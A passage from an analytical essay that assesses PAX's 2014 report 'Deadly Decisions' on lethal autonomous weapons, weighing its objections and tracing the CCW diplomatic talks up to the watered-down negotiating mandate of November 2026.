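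PAX's argument also assumes that opinion polls can measure the public conscience. Carpenter was more careful than the people who cite her, writing in Good Authority that she took no position on the clause's value and argued only that the public conscience, if relevant, could and should be measured. Her respondents' explanations are better evidence for PAX than the percentages, because opponents of the weapons tended to cite moral principles, whereas most supporters wanted to protect their own forces. Horowitz thought it "too early" to say that the weapons violate the clause, because opinion was still malleable.

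Human Rights Watch argued that open letters and statements by experts reflect the public conscience "even better than surveys do". Experts know more than poll respondents, but those who sign a letter against a weapon are self-selected. Also, if many people object because they expect machines to kill more civilians, a more accurate machine would weaken their objection, and the public conscience might then favour a weapon that PAX wants to ban permanently. The surveys are useful to a campaign that needs voters' support for a treaty, but they do not show that the weapons are already illegal.

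### A lower threshold for war

According to the second objection, democracies fight less when their own soldiers die. Coffins, grieving families and traumatised veterans make a war real to voters, who then pressure politicians. Sending machines would remove that pressure. Ekelhof and Struyk write that Vietnam and Iraq have "proven" that such costs restrain force. Those wars show that casualties can turn a public against a war, but also that governments can start and continue one despite the casualties.

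The chapter's other support is mostly quotations from philosophers, officers and a novelist. Such weak evidence was common at the time. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Marcus Schulzke observe that arguments about drones and public support had rested largely on anecdotes, a handful of polls and speculation. They instead ran survey experiments on Americans and found "important but nuanced effects". These results partly support the objection, but not its simplest form, that removing the risk to soldiers removes the public's restraint. Horowitz's experiment also supports part of the mechanism, since people were more supportive of autonomous weapons that would protect American troops. But accepting a weapon for a war already under way is different from accepting the war, and no survey can show what a cabinet would do.

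The objection that killer robots make war too easy is probably not about autonomy. Ekelhof and Struyk acknowledge that crossbows, cannon and aircraft also moved soldiers out of danger, but answer that with killer robots the military risk seems to "disappear completely". That risk has already disappeared for the crew of a remote-controlled drone, since a pilot thousands of kilometres away gains no safety when software takes over the choice of target. If sparing soldiers makes war too easy, the argument applies equally to drones, cruise missiles and even good body armour, none of which the paper proposes to ban.

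Autonomy could let a few people use many weapons. A thousand remote-controlled aircraft need many trained people, some of whom may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, while a thousand autonomous ones may need only a few. Ekelhof and Struyk quote the novelist Daniel Suarez's warning that such weapons "risk recentralizing power into very few hands". This is a better argument than the one about coffins because it doesn't depend on the government suffering fewer losses. However, the only evidence offered for it is Suarez's word. The objection also assumes that a country should not fight the wars that become easier, but the same weapons might let a government stop a massacre it would otherwise ignore.

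### Secrecy

Ekelhof and Struyk divide their sixth objection into secret development and secret use. States need not publish the results of their weapons reviews, and according to the paper, only five states, including the United States, had established procedures for them. France and the United Kingdom had told the ICRC that they carried out reviews, but had not released the instructions for them.

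The best example is the American Predator drone, which lawyers first approved for surveillance. When the military later armed it with Hellfire missiles, the legal office decided that the combination needed no new review because it had already approved the aircraft and the missile separately. This is why Ekelhof and Struyk worry that scrutiny of autonomous systems will come too late. The problem may be worse than they describe, because a software update could remove a weapon's need for permission to fire without visibly changing the hardware. The legal review in the 2012 American directive partly addressed this, but the directive binds only the United States.

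The evidence about use is weaker. American drone strikes in Pakistan were clandestine, and for a long time the CIA did not acknowledge the programme. But people operated those drones, and officials chose to keep the strikes secret. Ekelhof and Struyk concede that drone strikes are "hardly covert or deniable". They instead cite a 2009 book's forecast of autonomous weapons the size of an insect or a grain of sand. An attack by such a device would be hard to trace, mainly because the device is so small.

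Autonomous weapons remove one source of information, the soldier who comes home and talks. They could also add another, since a machine can record what its sensors detected and why it fired. Law and politics determine whether anyone outside the government sees that record, so the objection supports mandatory disclosure more than it supports a ban.

### Fear, hatred and retaliation

Ekelhof and Struyk rely on *Living Under Drones* for their seventh objection. Law clinics at Stanford and New York University published the report in September 2012. It collects first-hand testimony from Pakistan and describes anxiety and psychological trauma among people who lived with drones constantly overhead. Such testimony can establish that the fear was real and severe, but not how it would compare with fear of crewed bombers or whether the absence of a pilot contributed to it.

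Ekelhof and Struyk ask readers to imagine how much worse fully autonomous weapons would be. But a villager who hears an aircraft cannot tell whether a person or a program will choose the target. The testimony describes constant presence and sudden death, which a human crew can inflict just as well. Autonomy would make the fear worse if it allowed far more aircraft to stay overhead, or if knowing that no human was watching frightened people more.

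*Deadly Decisions* cites a 2012 Salon article by Jefferson Morley as evidence that drones breed hatred. According to Morley, al-Qaida in Yemen had 200 to 300 members and no territory when American drone attacks began in December 2009, and later had more than 1,000 members and governed towns. These figures don't establish that the attacks caused the growth. A mass uprising shook the Yemeni state in 2011, which would have helped an armed group take towns even without drones.

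A footnote elsewhere in the paper gives a more telling example. In December 2013 an American drone killed at least 13 people in a convoy on its way to a wedding in Yemen, apparently because it was mistaken for an al-Qaida convoy. Such a strike could easily cause hatred, but this drone had a human crew. If the anger comes mainly from civilian deaths, this objection depends on the third one, because the hatred autonomous weapons caused would rise or fall with the number of civilians they killed. Ekelhof and Struyk give another reason for anger, which is that killing from complete safety looks cowardly and shows contempt for the enemy. That is plausible, but it also applies to drones with pilots.

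"Deadly Decisions" also predicts that enemies who cannot reach an army of machines will attack civilians at home. It quotes Christopher Coker, a professor of international relations, who linked the American wish to spare soldiers to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks came before the United States had fired a missile from a drone in combat, so they cannot be an example of a reaction to unmanned weapons, let alone autonomous ones. The paper's other argument is that data-rich societies make their citizens easy for machines to find. This is a real vulnerability, but a society has it whether or not its army uses killer robots.

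### Proliferation

The most striking evidence for the eighth objection, that the weapons will spread, is an estimate that one could cost as little as £250. The text attributes this estimate to Noel Sharkey, but the footnote cites a 2009 book by the political scientist Armin Krishnan. The figure is for a very crude weapon. Ekelhof and Struyk explain that armed groups would probably have primitive versions, such as a sentry gun that fires at anyone who comes near, and that the more intelligent weapons armies want are beyond such groups' abilities. The summary box omits this distinction and calls the weapons "relatively cheap and easy to copy".

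A treaty banning autonomous weapons would do little to prevent the crude gun, because someone with a few hundred pounds can build it even if no state ever develops such a weapon. PAX's argument works better for sophisticated weapons, which are expensive to invent but may be cheap to copy because much of their value lies in software. A decision by rich states not to develop them could therefore keep everyone else from getting them.

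Hezbollah is the paper's only example of an armed group with a relevant weapon. Ekelhof and Struyk write that in 2006 it attacked an Israeli ship with an armed drone supplied by Iran. Their only source is a press report of 14 July 2006, published too early in the war to settle what hit the ship. If it was a missile, as it is in later accounts, the example does not involve a drone. Even if it was a drone, Hezbollah received it from an allied state, so the example does not show that armed groups can copy such weapons cheaply.

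Weapons with real autonomy already existed in 2014 or have appeared since. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Once it has found a target that fits its program, the people who launched it can no longer stop it. By the paper's own definition, Harpy is a fully autonomous weapon, although it hunts equipment. *Algorithmic Aversion?* names the United States, China and Russia as leading developers, followed by Israel, Singapore and South Korea. None of these six countries is the kind of actor that worries PAX most.

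Reports from the recent wars in Ukraine and Iran need to be read more cautiously, because they don't establish that a machine has chosen on its own to kill a particular person. Jungherr and colleagues write that autonomous drones and ground robots have become an important feature of Ukraine's defence against Russia. This confirms that the technology has spread to a major war, but "autonomous" may refer to navigation or to the last seconds of an attack on a target that a person chose. The American air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets, and reports of civilian casualties followed. Jungherr and colleagues treat this as decision support, in which software proposes targets and people are supposed to decide.

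Proliferation can also be an argument for building the weapons. Ekelhof and Struyk acknowledge that governments want to stay ahead of their enemies, and the Gallup poll suggests that the public agrees once a rival builds the weapons first. Axios noted in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) that American defence officials describe the competition with China in the same terms. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more risks in AI are slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they fear being left without it. So the expected spread of the weapons is an argument for a ban only if states believe that their rivals would comply.

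The last part of the objection concerns what happens when two sides' autonomous weapons meet. No state will tell an enemy how its algorithms work, so nobody can test this in advance. Sharkey imagined the machines crashing into each other or releasing their weapons in the wrong place. Existing systems give some reason for concern. The highly automated Patriot air-defence system has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, even though its own forces could have described those aircraft to it in detail. Designers would have less information about a hostile system, and operators would have less time if the two systems reacted to each other faster than a person could follow. This part of the objection depends least on price or on who owns the weapons, because the danger comes from autonomy itself and would remain even if only a few responsible states had them.

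## The report in the Geneva talks and the campaign for a ban

PAX wanted *Deadly Decisions* to inform the first diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. The paper reached those talks, but it is hard to show that it changed any government's mind, because diplomats had already heard many of its arguments elsewhere.

After its presentation in London in February 2014, the report's best documented appearance was at a side event in Geneva on 15 May, the third day of the CCW meeting. Struyk said that PAX had "just issued" the report, mentioned that there were copies at the back of the room, and went through all eight objections. She added that delegates had mentioned many of them over the previous days.

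Struyk's own examples suggest that these objections came from elsewhere, though some delegates may have read the paper. At the Human Rights Council in 2013, Brazil raised the moral problem of giving robots power over life and death. The Holy See told the CCW the same year that life-and-death decisions need a person capable of moral reasoning. The European Parliament called for a ban in February 2014, the month of the London presentation, which is probably too early for the paper to have influenced it.

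### The meeting of May 2014

Wareham puts attendance at the meeting at 86 governments in one place and, citing the UN's count, 87 in another. Either figure was a record for a CCW meeting of this kind. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots sent 40 people. No government said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, and none defended them vigorously, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their possible benefits.

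Wareham's notes and Struyk's speech show how far the delegations' concerns overlapped with PAX's:

| PAX's objection | What delegations said |
|---|---|
| Killing without a heart | Ecuador questioned how machines could replace soldiers who feel compassion. Germany did not want society to get used to weapons that decide over life and death. |
| Lowering the threshold | Japan warned that the weapons could make force easier to use. Pakistan asked how anyone could justify that. |
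| Distinction and proportionality | Sweden said that the law effectively ruled the weapons out for the time being. Japan found it questionable whether they could comply. |
| Accountability gap | Mali asked whether states that develop the weapons could face sanctions. Sweden said that states are responsible for using them. |
| The lack of transparency | Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted to discuss transparency measures. |
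| Unanticipated consequences | Pakistan asked how the side under attack might respond. |
| Proliferation | India asked for attention to proliferation, and Belarus feared an arms race. |

Most of these governments did not share PAX's conclusion. Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. Japan treated the lower threshold as a reason for safety measures, and Switzerland brought up transparency along with better weapons reviews. Sweden's remark about responsibility counts against the accountability objection, because Sweden named someone who must answer for the weapon.

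The main common ground was that people should keep meaningful human control over targeting and attack. Most governments that spoke stressed this, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, while the United States kept to the phrase "appropriate" levels of human judgment. The French chair, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, reflected the common ground in his report and listed a pre-emptive ban as one possible way forward. PAX had promoted meaningful human control, but the phrase came from its British ally Article 36. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, warned the meeting that the concept could cast doubt on many weapons already in use.

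Human Rights Watch has a better claim to have helped start the talks. Its *Losing Humanity* was the first in-depth report on the subject by a non-profit organisation, and the CCW agreed to hold the meeting exactly a year later. Wareham, who points out the interval, worked for Human Rights Watch, and the dates alone do not prove that the report was the cause. Heyns's report to the Human Rights Council also mattered, because it prompted the first debate among governments in May 2013. Both reports came out before states decided to talk. PAX presented *Deadly Decisions* three months after that decision, too late to put the subject on the agenda, and relied on *Losing Humanity* for much of its technical material. *Deadly Decisions* was probably most useful to people already involved, as a short summary of the case that emphasised ethics more than a legal report would have.

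### What PAX did next

PAX's organising is easier to trace than the paper's influence. By May 2014, PAX had started a letter in which religious leaders could call for a ban, and Struyk reported positive replies from Desmond Tutu, the Quakers and Islamic groups. According to PAX's leaflet *10 reasons to ban killer robots*, more than 160 religious leaders had called for a ban and 22 states were in favour of one. The leaflet is undated, but its latest source is from August 2017.

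The leaflet revises the original objections. PAX wrote that the weapons were "unlikely" to obey the rules on distinction and proportionality, whereas the 2014 summary boxes had said that machines could not apply them. Secrecy is no longer a separate objection. The leaflet adds entries on an arms race, unpredictable behaviour, conflicts that escalate faster than people can intervene, and the small number of people needed to deploy many weapons. Ekelhof and Struyk had mentioned most of these briefly, and several are stronger than the objections the 2014 report put first, because they depend on autonomy itself. Seven of the leaflet's ten reasons concern security, which may have appealed more to defence ministries than an argument about compassion.

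The leaflet lists Heyns among those who had called for a pre-emptive ban and cites his 2013 report, but in that report he asked only for a moratorium.

PAX also began to study actual products, filling a gap in *Deadly Decisions*, which had argued mostly by analogy. Its 2017 report *Where to Draw the Line* described weapons with growing autonomy that manufacturers were already developing or selling. In 2019, *Don't Be Evil?* assessed 50 technology companies by the risk that their work would contribute to lethal autonomous weapons and rated 21 of them, including Amazon and Microsoft, as high concern. *Slippery Slope*, published the same year, examined arms manufacturers.

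Looking at real weapons also makes a total ban harder to defend, since few governments would give up the guns that protect their ships from missiles. PAX's present position avoids this problem by prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, a division similar to the one the ICRC recommended to states in 2021. PAX has retreated from its 2014 demand, but the change is sensible because a treaty can now regulate how people use a ship's gun without first settling whether the gun is "fully" autonomous.

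### Ekelhof and the "wider loop"

Merel Ekelhof later studied how armed forces choose and attack targets. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she argued that the debate focused too much on the moment when a weapon selects and engages a target. In a planned air strike, commanders set objectives, analysts identify possible targets, lawyers and planners assess the expected harm, and a commander approves the attack, often long before an aircraft takes off. The pilot may then release a guided bomb at coordinates other people chose, without seeing the target.

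This ordinary strike may fail the test if meaningful control must belong to the last person who acts before impact, even though nobody calls the bomb a killer robot. The strike passes if control can be spread across the whole process, but then an autonomous weapon might pass too if its users have planned its mission thoroughly. Ekelhof developed this argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), urging negotiators to start from military practice instead of an ideal of one operator controlling one weapon.

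This fits poorly with the first objection in the paper she wrote with Struyk, where the moral problem is that no human makes the decision at the moment of attack. But weapons still differ in how much planners have assessed beforehand. Planners who approve a strike on a building have assessed that building, while those who send out a weapon to search a large area have assessed only a type of target. Her later work lets negotiators ask what the people involved knew about the particular target and how recently they had checked, which is more useful than asking whether a human is in the loop.

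The government of the Netherlands, where PAX is based, also adopted the concept of meaningful human control that PAX promoted, but used it to justify regulation without a general ban. At the Geneva meeting in 2014, the Netherlands said that autonomous weapons were "probably" not inherently illegal and asked how the law might recognise meaningful human control. In 2015 two bodies that advise the government, one on international affairs and one on international law, reported jointly that people keep meaningful control if they decide which kinds of target a weapon may attack and whether to deploy it, which places them in the "wider loop". The two bodies did not recommend the ban or the moratorium that PAX wanted.

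### From expert talks to an agreed text

States set up the diplomatic process that PAX had asked for. After three informal meetings, a formal Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026. These votes show wide concern, but they are not binding, and a state can support a resolution that calls for talks without wanting a treaty.

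The moratorium never happened. States did not agree to pause the use of autonomous weapons while they talked, let alone research and testing.

PAX's third recommendation, that states develop policies and work out what meaningful human control is, had more success. From 2024 the expert group met under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who gave it a draft to revise at each session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the definition in *Deadly Decisions*, though the similarity probably comes more from common usage since 2012 than from the report's influence.

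The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch summarized the text at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By this account, the text describes the weapons, affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, and requires human judgment and control to ensure that users comply with that law. It also covers accountability and reducing risks throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result".

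According to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), the Dutch government also welcomed the text as a breakthrough, although it is non-binding. For PAX the result was mixed. The text addresses the concerns behind the objections about distinction, proportionality and accountability, but In den Bosch's summary did not mention human dignity or the danger that wars become easier to start.

The word "meaningful" had also lost support. By September 2025, delegates were debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later, campaigners held a side event in Geneva on what they called the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The event is listed in the programme of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

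States can agree on a phrase and still disagree about its effect. Türkiye accepted the text but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that its references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for obeying the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Nearly everyone could support human control in 2014 partly because nobody had said what it would forbid. Twelve years later, the states most wary of a treaty still wanted to leave that undefined.

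### The case for and against a treaty

By autumn 2026 the dispute was more about whether to negotiate binding rules than about what the weapons can do. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the agreed text was well below its expectations because a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute, but it still considered the text a solid basis for a treaty. Austria argued that states need legal clarity, that many national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing.

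Austria then joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they are about three quarters of its 128 parties.

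Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It held that existing law fully covers these weapons and that they could reduce the harm war does. Arkin and Sassòli had made much the same argument in 2014. The United States largely prefers to let individual states impose their own controls in line with existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents. All three countries make advanced weapons, and wanting fewer limits on developing them is an obvious further motive.

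The opponents' legal argument is reasonable but incomplete. The rules on distinction and proportionality do apply to autonomous weapons, and a new treaty might restrict systems that could be used lawfully. But general rules leave each government to judge how large an area a weapon may search and for how long, and governments competing with one another have little reason to judge strictly. If existing law already requires real human control, putting that requirement in a treaty should change little for these states. Their resistance suggests that they expect a written rule to require more of them than they now accept.

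Some governments took positions between the two camps. The United Kingdom wanted a mandate that would preserve the consensus reached in September. China supported developing new rules within the CCW, but through a mandate acceptable to all. Its statement in September was noticeably more cautious than its position in 2016, when, according to PAX's leaflet, it became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to call for a binding instrument.

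### The conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for new law, so his judgement of the outcome is partisan, but the sequence of drafts he describes is specific and fits the news agencies' reports.

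Russia held up the agenda on the first day, but a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support. About a dozen states wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. By Thursday evening, the proposal's main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

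Supporters of a treaty gave up one element after another during Friday night. The protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without saying that it must be binding.

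In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". He expected the coming work to establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows under regulation. That is close to the division PAX now supports, but the mandate does not require anyone to reach it. The reference to prohibitions was among the last wording to be removed.

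Reactions depended on what people compared the result with. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward". It was one compared with another mandate merely to discuss the subject, since states now have an instrument to draft and a deadline. The campaign called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

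The consensus rule explains much of this result. Any party to the CCW can block a decision, but the threat to do so is more useful to states that oppose new rules. They lose little if a conference fails, because the weapons stay as lawful as they were. States that want a treaty lose the whole process, so they have a reason to accept weaker wording each time. Support for a treaty could therefore grow from five governments to a majority of nearly a hundred without giving them the power to decide anything. The same rule will apply when the experts finish in 2028.

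In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to a pre-emptive ban on blinding laser weapons, a precedent that delegates mentioned often in 2014. But those lasers were a narrow class of weapon that armies could do without. Autonomy can be added to almost every kind of aircraft, ship and missile, and the leading military powers expect to need it.

Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so, concluding treaties in 1997 and 2008. They got clear prohibitions because they did not need the agreement of Russia or the United States, neither of which has joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could set a standard and restrain the states that join, and might in time put pressure on others. But at first it would probably not bind the countries best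 able to build the weapons.
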